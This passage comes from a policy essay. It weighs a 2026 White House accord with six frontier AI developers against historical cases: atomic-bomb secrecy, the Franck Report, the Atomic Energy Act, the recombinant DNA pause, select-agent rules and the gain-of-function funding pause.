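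The arrangements improve on the June order in one respect, because the accord sets the same terms for six competitors instead of singling out one company. If officials also apply the framework evenly, a laboratory can no longer complain that a rival's equally capable model wasn't reviewed. While the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

### Too little law or too much discretion

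The administration argues for working with the companies. Its June order rejected "overly burdensome regulation", and Clayton called the force's first meeting "very good". This approach has some merit. A bill with four layers of control could have spent years in Congress, while the White House obtained six signatures in one day and a set of dates nine weeks later. Talks also let officials correct a mistake quickly, as they did in June when they exempted whole institutions. But so far the accord has mostly produced promises to act in December and January.

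People who think the accord is too weak doubt that outside evaluators can do what it expects of them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from a test beyond the setting it was run in. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said they are less accurate for many agents working together, which was the situation at Hugging Face, than for a single model.

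A statute wouldn't solve the scientific problem of predicting how a model will behave in the world, but it could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided, with evaluators working without uniform rules and possibly having conflicts of interest. Under the accord a company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who delivers bad news may lose the contract. The government could choose the auditors, or require companies to give them a minimum level of access, without waiting for the science to improve.

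The Cato Institute, by contrast, argues that the executive can already take a model off the market with little justification, because no statute or published standard constrains it. No agency is clearly responsible for judging whether a company has kept its commitments, and no threshold defines failure. Cato suspects that the "voluntary" agreements are partly jawboning, with officials using threats to get what they want. It also warns that a president could use the same powers to punish a company for speech, for example on the grounds that its model is "too woke".

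The timing of the threats supports only part of the point about jawboning. Michael spoke as a member of the force, which Trump announced after the accord, so his threat can't explain why the six executives signed. The June order might explain it, since all six had seen what happened to Anthropic. Michael's threat could still explain why companies keep their promises, which may not much bother someone who wants safer models. The danger to speech is more speculative. Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission intends to act against companies over ideological bias that it considers deceptive, but that is a separate power, and Cato gives no example of officials using export controls against companies over such bias.

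Companies can take the government to court, as Legion and Anthropic both did, so Cato goes too far in saying they cannot. But lawsuits are slow, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. The legal limits on the government's discretion therefore offer a company little protection during the weeks that matter most to it.

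Cato and the critics of the accord could both be right. A laboratory can ignore its promise to hire an auditor without breaking any law, and it could also lose its foreign customers for displeasing an official. A testing statute with published standards and a right of appeal would address both complaints. Amodei requested roughly this in June, although Cato might well oppose the rest of his request.

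Reason, a libertarian magazine, puts more of the blame on safety advocates, whom it accuses of promoting concentration. Some arrangements since June do favour large organisations, such as the early return of Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Six of the richest companies in the world will now write the testing standards. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton might go further and let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers. If membership became compulsory, the incumbents could write rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, as Yandle's theory would predict.

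But Reason's charge is less convincing as a description of what the advocates asked for. Officials chose the trusted partners, over the objection of the chief executive whose company benefits most from being large. The accord burdens its six signatories but not start-ups. A limit on the pace of frontier development would bind the leading companies first and give smaller ones time to catch up, unless regulators set the threshold so low that it applied to every company. Many people who warn about AI also fear concentrated power, so they have reason to oppose a self-regulatory organisation run by the leading companies. The force's promised consultations with public interest groups give them a chance to do so before February.

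## Scientists who warned about atomic weapons and recombinant DNA

The Super Intelligence Force won't finish its review until February 2027, so it is too early to say where the AI warnings of 2026 will lead. In two older cases, some of the people who gave the warning later fought the response. Physicists warned the American government about atomic bombs from 1939, and biologists warned in 1974 about recombinant DNA, a new way of combining genes. The commission that called in 2024 for a race to artificial general intelligence named its proposal after the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Several physicists who worked on the Manhattan Project spent 1945 trying to stop the government from using the bombs.

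### Keeping fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany to escape the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could break up another atom, and the energy released would grow very quickly. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he then had in mind. He had also applied for patents, hoping to control how people used his ideas, but they suspected he wanted money.

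In January 1939 Szilard learned that German chemists had split uranium with neutrons. If the split released more neutrons, someone might be able to build a bomb, and he wanted to keep this possibility from the German government. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" and put the chance at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi said that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

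In March, experiments at Columbia showed that the extra neutrons existed. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* quotes Szilard as having little doubt that night "that the world was headed for grief". Fermi still wanted to publish, but gave way to the majority and arranged for the Physical Review to hold the papers. Szilard's friends then proposed a wider scheme in which laboratories would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would wait before printing them. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back future work.

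Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group expected others to publish first, which might have cost it funding for research on nuclear power. An American news report had also wrongly suggested that the Washington laboratory had announced the same discovery. The request came from two refugees with little standing, and Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Niels Bohr. Columbia then published too.

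The French group's next paper estimated that a uranium nucleus releases three or four neutrons when it splits. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments about uranium. Publishing it therefore helped start the German research that Szilard feared, which shows that openness can be dangerous as well as secrecy.

A second attempt to withhold research worked better. In 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, and after some argument Fermi agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Carbon could therefore serve as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded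 journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided what they could print.

The government had no part in the physicists' self-censorship. In April, an admiral had suggested to Szilard that they censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Of all Szilard's requests, this was the one fulfilled most exactly, and other physicists fulfilled it.

### The letter to Roosevelt

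Szilard's best-known warning began as a plan to write to Belgium. In July 1939 he and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they drove to Long Island to ask for his help. Szilard then met Alexander Sachs, an economist who offered to take a letter to President Roosevelt in person. Szilard drafted it, and Einstein signed it on 2 August. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, one obvious reason for choosing Einstein was that Roosevelt had heard of him but not of Szilard.

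Einstein (1939) warned Roosevelt in the letter that a chain reaction might lead to extremely powerful bombs. He asked Roosevelt to consider appointing someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium, and speed up experiments with the help of private donors and industrial laboratories. He closed by saying that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He didn't ask the government to build a bomb, though that seems the most likely reason for telling Roosevelt about the mines.

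Szilard says he wanted only the government's "blessing", which would help him raise money from foundations. At the first meeting of the new Uranium Committee, in October, an army officer, Colonel Adamson, asked how much the physicists needed. Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 in all. Adamson argued at length that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case the army's budget could perhaps be cut, and Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

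The money didn't arrive until the following spring. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States experimented with chain reactions in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. To get attention, he told Einstein that he would publish his reactor paper unless the government asked him not to and took some action. Einstein passed this on, and the committee met again.

Secrecy had by then begun to work against the people who had asked for it. The committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, at first wanted to leave Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting because the subject was secret. In June he dissolved a technical group that included them. He feared a congressional inquiry if the project failed after the government had spent heavily on the advice of foreigners and recent citizens. Wigner politely offered to help with any defence work except uranium. In 2026 the Commerce Department's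 letter to Anthropic similarly shut out foreign employees who knew how to repair the model.

*Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) calls Einstein's 1939 letter "the letter that launched the arms race" and says that he described it as the greatest mistake of his life. The letter probably did less than that. It put uranium on the government's agenda and led to a slow committee and a small grant. The government decided to try to build a bomb in the autumn of 1941, after British scientists had reported that one small enough for an aeroplane was feasible. The army took over the project the following year. Roosevelt would still have seen the British report if he had never read Einstein's letter.

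### A bomb without a German rival

At first, the physicists and the officials both wanted to have the bomb before Germany did. Officials began to think about other uses early on. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, cites the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which the committee overseeing the project favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. One reason was that the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode.

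In March 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead". A month later, Groves wrote in a memorandum to the secretary of war (1945) that the bomb should win the war more quickly and save American lives, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead. These were serious reasons, especially in the middle of a war, but they were different from Szilard's reasons for going to Einstein.

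Szilard had changed his position too. In January 1944 he was urging the government to work faster and arguing for the bomb's use during the war, according to OSTI. He thought the public would never support the political changes needed for a lasting peace unless it had seen what the weapon could do. Germany was still fighting then, and he could reasonably change his mind as the facts changed, but his record as a critic of the bomb's use is less simple than the legend suggests.

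By March 1945 Leo Szilard was warning about what would come after the war. Roosevelt died before he could read Szilard's memorandum, so Szilard took it to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Both men thought the weapon mattered enormously, but Szilard wanted to discuss international control, while Byrnes, as Szilard remembered it, thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in eastern Europe.

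### The Franck Report and the petition

On 11 June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the War Department a longer argument. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because the basic physics was common knowledge, and that the country could not corner the world's uranium. A larger stock of bombs would not make it safe either, because a weaker enemy might strike first out of fear. The report concluded that the country's safety depended on an international agreement, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed.

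The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If the UN and the American public then approved, the United States might still use it on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum. Control could work by rationing uranium ore, or by tracking every pound of it from the mine. If officials thought control was hopeless, the report recommended delaying even a demonstration, because the arms race would start in earnest the morning after it and each month of delay would lengthen the American lead.

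The report came too late, because the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war, had already agreed on 1 June to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering note that Byers reads as an attempt to weaken it. Four days later a panel of four scientists, including Compton, Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, said they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Officials could therefore say, accurately, that they had consulted scientists and followed their advice.

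Censors later edited the report in ink. Franck and colleagues had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a German rocket, and the censors changed "million" to "thousand". They also softened a sentence saying that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone".

Szilard then tried a petition. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, the 3 July version, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Szilard weakened it to win more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*, neither the president nor the secretary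 of war saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Two later lists in the Manhattan Project's files divide the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and often record when a signer left the project. Gene Dannen, the editor who published the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists alone don't show what anyone did with them.

People still disagree about whether the scientists' plan would have ended the war. A demonstration might have failed or left Japan's leaders unmoved, and the invasion planned for November threatened enormous loss of life. Szilard said in 1960 that a demonstration had not been the real issue, since the United States could have negotiated. The record shows that Truman never received the petition, so he did not weigh it and reject it.

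### What Szilard foresaw

In 1947, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed excerpts from Szilard's March 1945 memorandum next to his *Letter to Stalin*. In the memorandum, he had correctly predicted that the United States would use atomic bombs on Japan before the war ended, that the first one would start an arms race with Russia, and that America would stay ahead for a few years. The Franck Report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and a few weeks after the first American test.

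He also foresaw long-range rockets carrying atomic bombs, and a point at which both countries could destroy each other's cities and extra bombs added little. He feared that agents would smuggle bombs into American cities by truck and that mutual fear would cause a preventive war, but neither has happened. The United States also has not dispersed its cities and factories, although the Franck Report considered dispersal the only effective alternative to international control.

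Szilard predicted the arms race in writing and tried to prevent it, so it still counts as an unintended consequence. The American bomb was not unintended, since he had wanted one in case Germany built its own. He seems not to have expected the United States to keep so much of its wartime secrecy in peacetime. In his memorandum he imagined the opposite, with foreign inspectors in American factories and legal protection for any engineer, Russian or American, who reported a violation.

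### The fight over the Atomic Energy Act

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and they became much more effective. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed long prison terms for security breaches. The House committee at first gave the bill a single day of hearings. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it, but younger scientists formed associations, wrote to newspapers and lobbied in Washington, and Szilard testified against it. The bill stalled, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

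The scientists also argued, less successfully, that there was no great secret left to protect. In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had been collecting atomic information. Senators rewrote McMahon's section on the dissemination of information and retitled it "Control of Information". They also gave the armed forces a committee to watch over the civilians.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created a commission of five civilians and gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material. It also defined nearly all information about atomic weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power as "restricted data" until the commission released it. The definition applied no matter who produced the information, so even an original idea from a physicist who had never worked for the government could be a state secret. People later called this "born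 secret". Anyone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

Scientists had already run into trouble before the act passed. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group of physicists who sent a book on fission to the publisher McGraw-Hill early in 1946. They said any physicist in any country could work out the book's contents from the government's published report and recent journals. The law was too unclear for this argument to settle the matter.

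The act also ended the sharing of atomic information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Nobody who had lobbied for civilian control had asked for an end to this cooperation. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue it after the war, but they kept the agreement secret, so most members of Congress voted without knowing about it. The act's secrecy rules were meant to limit the number of countries with the bomb, but they gave Britain one more reason to build its own. Britain decided to do so in January 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952. Congress didn't fully restore cooperation until 1958.

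The scientists came closest to their larger aim in March 1946, when a State Department committee proposed that an international agency take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that secret national programmes would be "a constant source of fear, incitement and friction", a warning similar to the Franck Report's. The American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, then added penalties that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Stalin might well have rejected a milder version too, since he already had spies in the Manhattan Project and a bomb programme of his own.

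The table compares three requests by the physicists with what the government did.

| | Einstein's letter and the Manhattan Project | Franck Report and the bombing of Japan | Scientists' campaign and the Atomic Energy Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Both aimed to forestall a German bomb; the government later aimed at Japan and a lasting lead | The scientists wanted to prevent an arms race; officials wanted to end the war sooner | Both wanted to govern atomic energy in peacetime; Congress also wanted to stop spies |
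| Legal instrument | The letter suggested informal contact and private money; the government set up a secret army programme | The scientists wanted a demonstration, then a treaty; the government gave a military order | A statute, as requested |
| Scope | The letter covered experiments and ore; the programme included whole new towns and factories | The scientists wanted rules for every country; the order concerned one enemy | The scientists wanted research to be open; the act covered nearly all atomic information, whoever produced it |
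| Who decides | The letter left the work with physicists; the army took it over | The scientists wanted political leaders to decide, with other nations sharing responsibility; American leaders decided alone | Civilians, as requested, with the military watching |

The physicists had the most success in the last column. By then the war was over, they could argue in public, and Congress had to pass legislation.

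### Biologists ask for a pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to DNA that could multiply inside a bacterium. They called the result recombinant DNA. They usually used the bacterium E. coli, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into E. coli, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

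In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in Science asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that used DNA from animal viruses. They wanted the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. They said the danger was only potential, and that they were asking for the pause because nobody yet knew how large the risk was.

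As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety measures that became stricter as the possible danger increased. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, which relied on weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The participants still wanted to rule out the most dangerous experiments.

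The NIH guidelines, published in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned several kinds of experiment. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH grants. The NIH already had this authority, and in this case it suited the request, because nearly every academic biologist who might do such an experiment depended on NIH money. The main gap was industry, which could ignore the guidelines.

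### Cambridge and Congress

The same month, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing on Harvard's plan for a laboratory to do some of the riskier experiments. Several Harvard scientists opposed it, including the biologist Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. In July the council asked for a three-month halt to such work and later extended the halt. It also appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom did this kind of research.

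The board heard months of testimony from both sides. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council made this law in February. Many biologists had dreaded what a panel of laypeople would do, but the panel reached a conclusion close to their own.

Other cities and states began to consider their own rules, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to regulate all recombinant DNA research, including research by companies. A House bill by Paul Rogers would have made the federal health department the regulator.

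| | Berg letter and Asilomar | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Kennedy's bill, 1977 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Organisms that might escape and cause disease | The same | The same |
| Legal instrument | A voluntary pause, then guidelines | Conditions on research grants | A statute with penalties |
| Scope | Researchers in every country | Institutions that received NIH money | Every American laboratory, including companies |
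| Who decides | Scientists, through an NIH committee | The NIH, advised mainly by scientists | A commission with a majority of non-scientists |

The guidelines matched what scientists had requested unusually closely. Kennedy's bill departed further from the request, and the last difference upset biologists most.

Many scientists lobbied against legislation to regulate recombinant DNA research, including some who had signed the letter warning of its risks. They argued that a statute would be hard to change as knowledge improved, and they also cited new evidence. Specialists who met in June 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of E. coli was very unlikely to turn into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic. Stanley Cohen, who had signed the letter, reported that living bacteria could join animal DNA to their own, which suggested that similar recombination might already occur in nature.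 Critics replied that his experimental conditions were artificial. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn, and Congress passed none of the other bills.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from the start of 1979 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed little or no special approval. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the research, which could mean either that the danger was small or that the early precautions worked. The experiments on survival and infection are better evidence, and most of them were reassuring. Drug companies and new biotechnology firms also wanted looser rules by then, so the scientific evidence was not the only source of pressure to relax them.

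### Two opposite complaints

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it, and by Asilomar he wanted to drop the pause. He later argued that the signatories had frightened the public about a danger for which they had no evidence, and had burdened biologists with years of paperwork. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, had warned at Asilomar that cautious advice from scientists could become law, as it very nearly did in Cambridge and in Congress.

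Berg continued to defend the letter. He thought the scientists had earned public trust by raising the problem themselves, and that this had helped them keep working. I think Berg has the better argument, judging by the dates alone. The delay to the riskiest experiments lasted a few years, and an industry grew out of the research soon afterwards. Watson's regret depends heavily on knowing how the experiments turned out, which nobody knew in 1974.

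The opposite complaint is that the scientists kept too much control. Kennedy said in 1975 that they had been making public policy in private, since they alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The organisers of Asilomar had also left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. This made agreement easier, because the participants could treat the problem as how to keep bacteria from escaping the laboratory. People who objected to altering living things at all had no place to say so.

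Watson's and Kennedy's complaints can't both be right about the amount of public involvement, but they rest on the same facts. Asilomar produced a narrow set of rules, written mostly by the people who would have to follow them. Watson thought even those rules were too much, while Kennedy objected that they settled a public question without involving the public.

### Why the biologists kept control

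The biologists could carry out the halt they asked for themselves, because only a few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments. The physicists had the same advantage in 1940, when they censored their own journals, and they also succeeded. But they could not build a bomb without ore, factories and an enormous amount of money. Once the government supplied these, it owned the result, and the physicists became employees who could give advice but not make the decisions.

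The physicists also had to argue in secret. The Franck Report went to the government through Compton, who disagreed with it, and the petition never reached President Truman. The biologists could write to Science, testify before Congress and publish their new results. When the physicists gained the same freedom after August 1945, they defeated the War Department's bill within months. This suggests that having to use secret channels contributed as much to their earlier failure as their argument did.

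The presence of an enemy mattered most in the physicists' case. Officials who feared Germany, and later the Soviet Union, treated a warning about a weapon as a reason to get it first. In 1975, the year of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, most biologists worried about an accident, which would harm the country that caused it as much as any other. Yet the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972. If American officials had known, they might have viewed the conference very differently, and the NIH might not have been put in charge of overseeing the research.

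Testing also affected the two warnings differently. Each experiment on weakened bacteria gave the biologists more reason to relax, and the guidelines were easy to loosen. The first atomic test confirmed what the physicists had said. A warning is much easier for scientists to manage if it proves exaggerated than if it proves correct, because a correct warning also makes others want the technology.

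Frontier AI has features of both cases. Developers own the models and can pause their own work, as the biologists did. But they have far more money at stake and more rivals, and officials already see AI as a contest with China. If the comparison holds, developers have the best chance of shaping the government's response while they can still act without its money or permission. After June 2026, they have less of that freedom.

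## Controls on pathogens, security software and encryption

The secrecy rules of 1946 probably slowed some physicists, but it is hard to say by how much. There are better records of four later controls, which covered dangerous pathogens, experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, software for breaking into computers, and encryption. For each one, somebody counted the laboratories, projects or machines affected, or at least recorded who its wording would cover.

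A change that follows a new control may have another cause. If anthrax research becomes more expensive after a new security law, the law may be responsible, but so may a surge in government funding that same year. Separating the two effects requires a comparison, ideally with similar research that the law didn't cover.

### The select agent rules

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with some training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection, using a fake laboratory letterhead with his home address. The collection's staff became suspicious when he called to complain that the order was late, and police found the vials unopened in his car's glove compartment. No law prohibited him from owning plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (*Pathogen Security*, 2015) knows the case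 well because he co-chaired the government committee that drafted a response, but this also gives him a stake in the rules' reputation.

The committee wanted to keep people like Harris from ordering dangerous pathogens, but it didn't want to hinder research. The American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members to comment on the draft, and the government adopted many of the suggestions it received. The 1997 rule listed 42 "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. Laboratories had to register before they shipped or received one.

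In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores made 22 people ill and killed five of them. The FBI asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the register, for a list of every laboratory that held the strain in the letters. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept the bacterium in its freezer since before 1997 had never needed to register.

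Congress closed this gap with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred several groups from handling select agents, including people convicted of serious crimes, illegal drug users, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and most citizens of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register the agents they possessed and had the attorney general check everyone who would have access to them.

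Some laboratory safety experts had expected the new rule to affect 200 to 250 laboratories. The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that the committee drafting it counted 1,653 that held listed agents or toxins. By the end of 2012, the register contained more than 400 facilities, some with several laboratories, and the government had approved over 13,000 people for access.

In 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory had acted alone in sending the letters. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. If the FBI was right, the list of barred persons was aimed at the wrong people. It covered criminals and certain foreigners, but this man had worked with anthrax for years with the government's permission.

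### What the rules did to research

The best attempt to measure the harm to research appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2010. Dias and colleagues, led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, collected the scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the two laws. They removed papers that the rules could hardly affect, such as literature reviews, then counted the remaining papers and their authors, institutions and foreign partners. They also matched the papers with federal research funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and isn't on the list.

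| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| Klebsiella (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant attributes the increases in the first two rows to the new laws. But papers on Klebsiella also became about 1.5 times as expensive, and the laws can't explain that. Dividing by this general increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

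Even the smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Federal spending on biodefence had jumped after the letters, and a sudden increase in funding usually produces fewer papers per dollar, since some of it goes on buildings and vaccine development. Klebsiella researchers got no such increase, so comparing against them corrects for ordinary inflation but not for the jump in funding. Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research people were doing, including the cost of keeping monkeys in high-security laboratories. The gap between anthrax and Ebola is another reason for caution, because both were under the same rules. The rules may have affected Ebola researchers less because they already worked in the most secure laboratories, but the gap could equally reflect how the new money was spent.

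Judging by the interviews, the rules probably caused some of the increase. Researchers told Casman that paperwork could double the time a project took, and that they were spending research money on cameras, guards and walls. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that her clearance to enter a top-security laboratory had taken about a month in 1998, and that newcomers now waited six to nine months. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. The two laws were not her only obstacle, because the Army adds its own rules to the federal ones and the sample was in Germany.

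Other results in the study were better than critics had feared. The number of papers on Ebola and anthrax rose after 2002, new scientists entered the field, and the work spread to more institutions instead of concentrating in a few. However, authors left the field faster than before, which didn't happen among Klebsiella researchers. American scientists collaborated with foreign scientists on more Ebola papers and fewer anthrax papers. The anthrax decline is hard to attribute to the rules, because it occurred in research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, the kind of research the rules affected least.

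Some curators are also said to have destroyed collections of microbes to avoid registering them, though there is no reliable figure for these losses. Morse says officials worked hard to find new holders for unwanted collections, and that nobody knows how many had already disappeared for lack of money.

The benefits are harder to measure than the costs. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of possible losses or accidental releases, and none involved a theft. Of 3,412 shipments, one went missing, and the FBI concluded that a courier's facility had destroyed it. This record is reassuring, but there is no equivalent count from before the rules, so it does not show that they prevented thefts or losses. The rules probably help most with smallpox, which survives only in laboratories, and less with anthrax, which a trained person could isolate from nature. Despite the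 costs, 93.4% of investigators in one survey that Morse cites said that the government should regulate these agents.

### More laboratories, and a correction

The American government also responded to the letters by building laboratories. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, counts 415 registered laboratories at biosafety level 3 in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. Level 3 is meant for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease, often through the air. For most of the previous 50 years, only two American institutions had laboratories at level 4, the highest, but by 2009 seven such laboratories were operating and more were under construction.

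GAO attributes this growth mainly to the new biodefence programmes, which were spending $1 billion a year on research. The select agent rules didn't cause it, and may have slowed it by adding to costs. The figures are rough because they leave out laboratories that hold no select agents, and because one institution may count a room as a laboratory where another counts a whole suite.

The White House's science office denied that there had been any expansion or increase in risk. GAO replied in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) that the number of registered laboratories had reached 1,495 by 2010, and that each new one adds to the national risk because every laboratory has some chance of an accident. This is right if the older laboratories stay as they were, but the total risk could fall even as the number rose if better equipment made them much safer. Nobody had the data to check. The growth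 resulted from an attack that the FBI blamed on someone who already had access to dangerous pathogens, and it gave many more people that access.

The rules at first treated every listed agent alike, so a laboratory holding a fairly mild one needed the same precautions as one holding Ebola. In 2009 a federal advisory board recommended that the government shorten the list or divide it by risk. In July 2010 President Obama ordered a top tier for the agents most likely to cause mass casualties or great economic damage, and officials chose 13. Laboratories that hold them need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and continuing checks on their staff, which finally addressed the danger from insiders. The tiers tightened the rules for top-tier agents more than they relaxed them for the rest, and the 2025 paper *Trimming tiers* still argues for matching the list more closely to risk.

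Germany managed without a new biosecurity law. Its officials treated bioterrorism as an infectious disease problem and relied on safety laws that go back to 1900. But Germany had only hoaxes in 2001, so its example doesn't show how it would have reacted to five deaths.

### Viruses that spread between ferrets

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Critics feared that someone might repeat the experiments to make a weapon, or that a modified virus might escape.

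That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that Science and Nature publish the findings without the details needed to repeat them. In January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work for a year. The board read revised versions of the papers in March and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both appeared in full. The Dutch government had meanwhile applied a rule about the spread of weapons to Fouchier's revised paper, making him get an export licence before he sent it to Science.

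Supporters of such experiments argue that they may show which wild viruses are close to causing a pandemic, while those who want restrictions argue that an accident could start one. Many scientists think a laboratory or a vaccine trial brought back the flu strain that reappeared in 1977. In July 2014 a group of scientists who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits.

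In October 2014, the White House announced a pause in federal funding for new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or help them spread through the air. The health department (HHS) explained in *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) that it would assess the value and dangers of the research. HHS said that work under existing contracts had to stop, while researchers with existing grants were asked to stop voluntarily.

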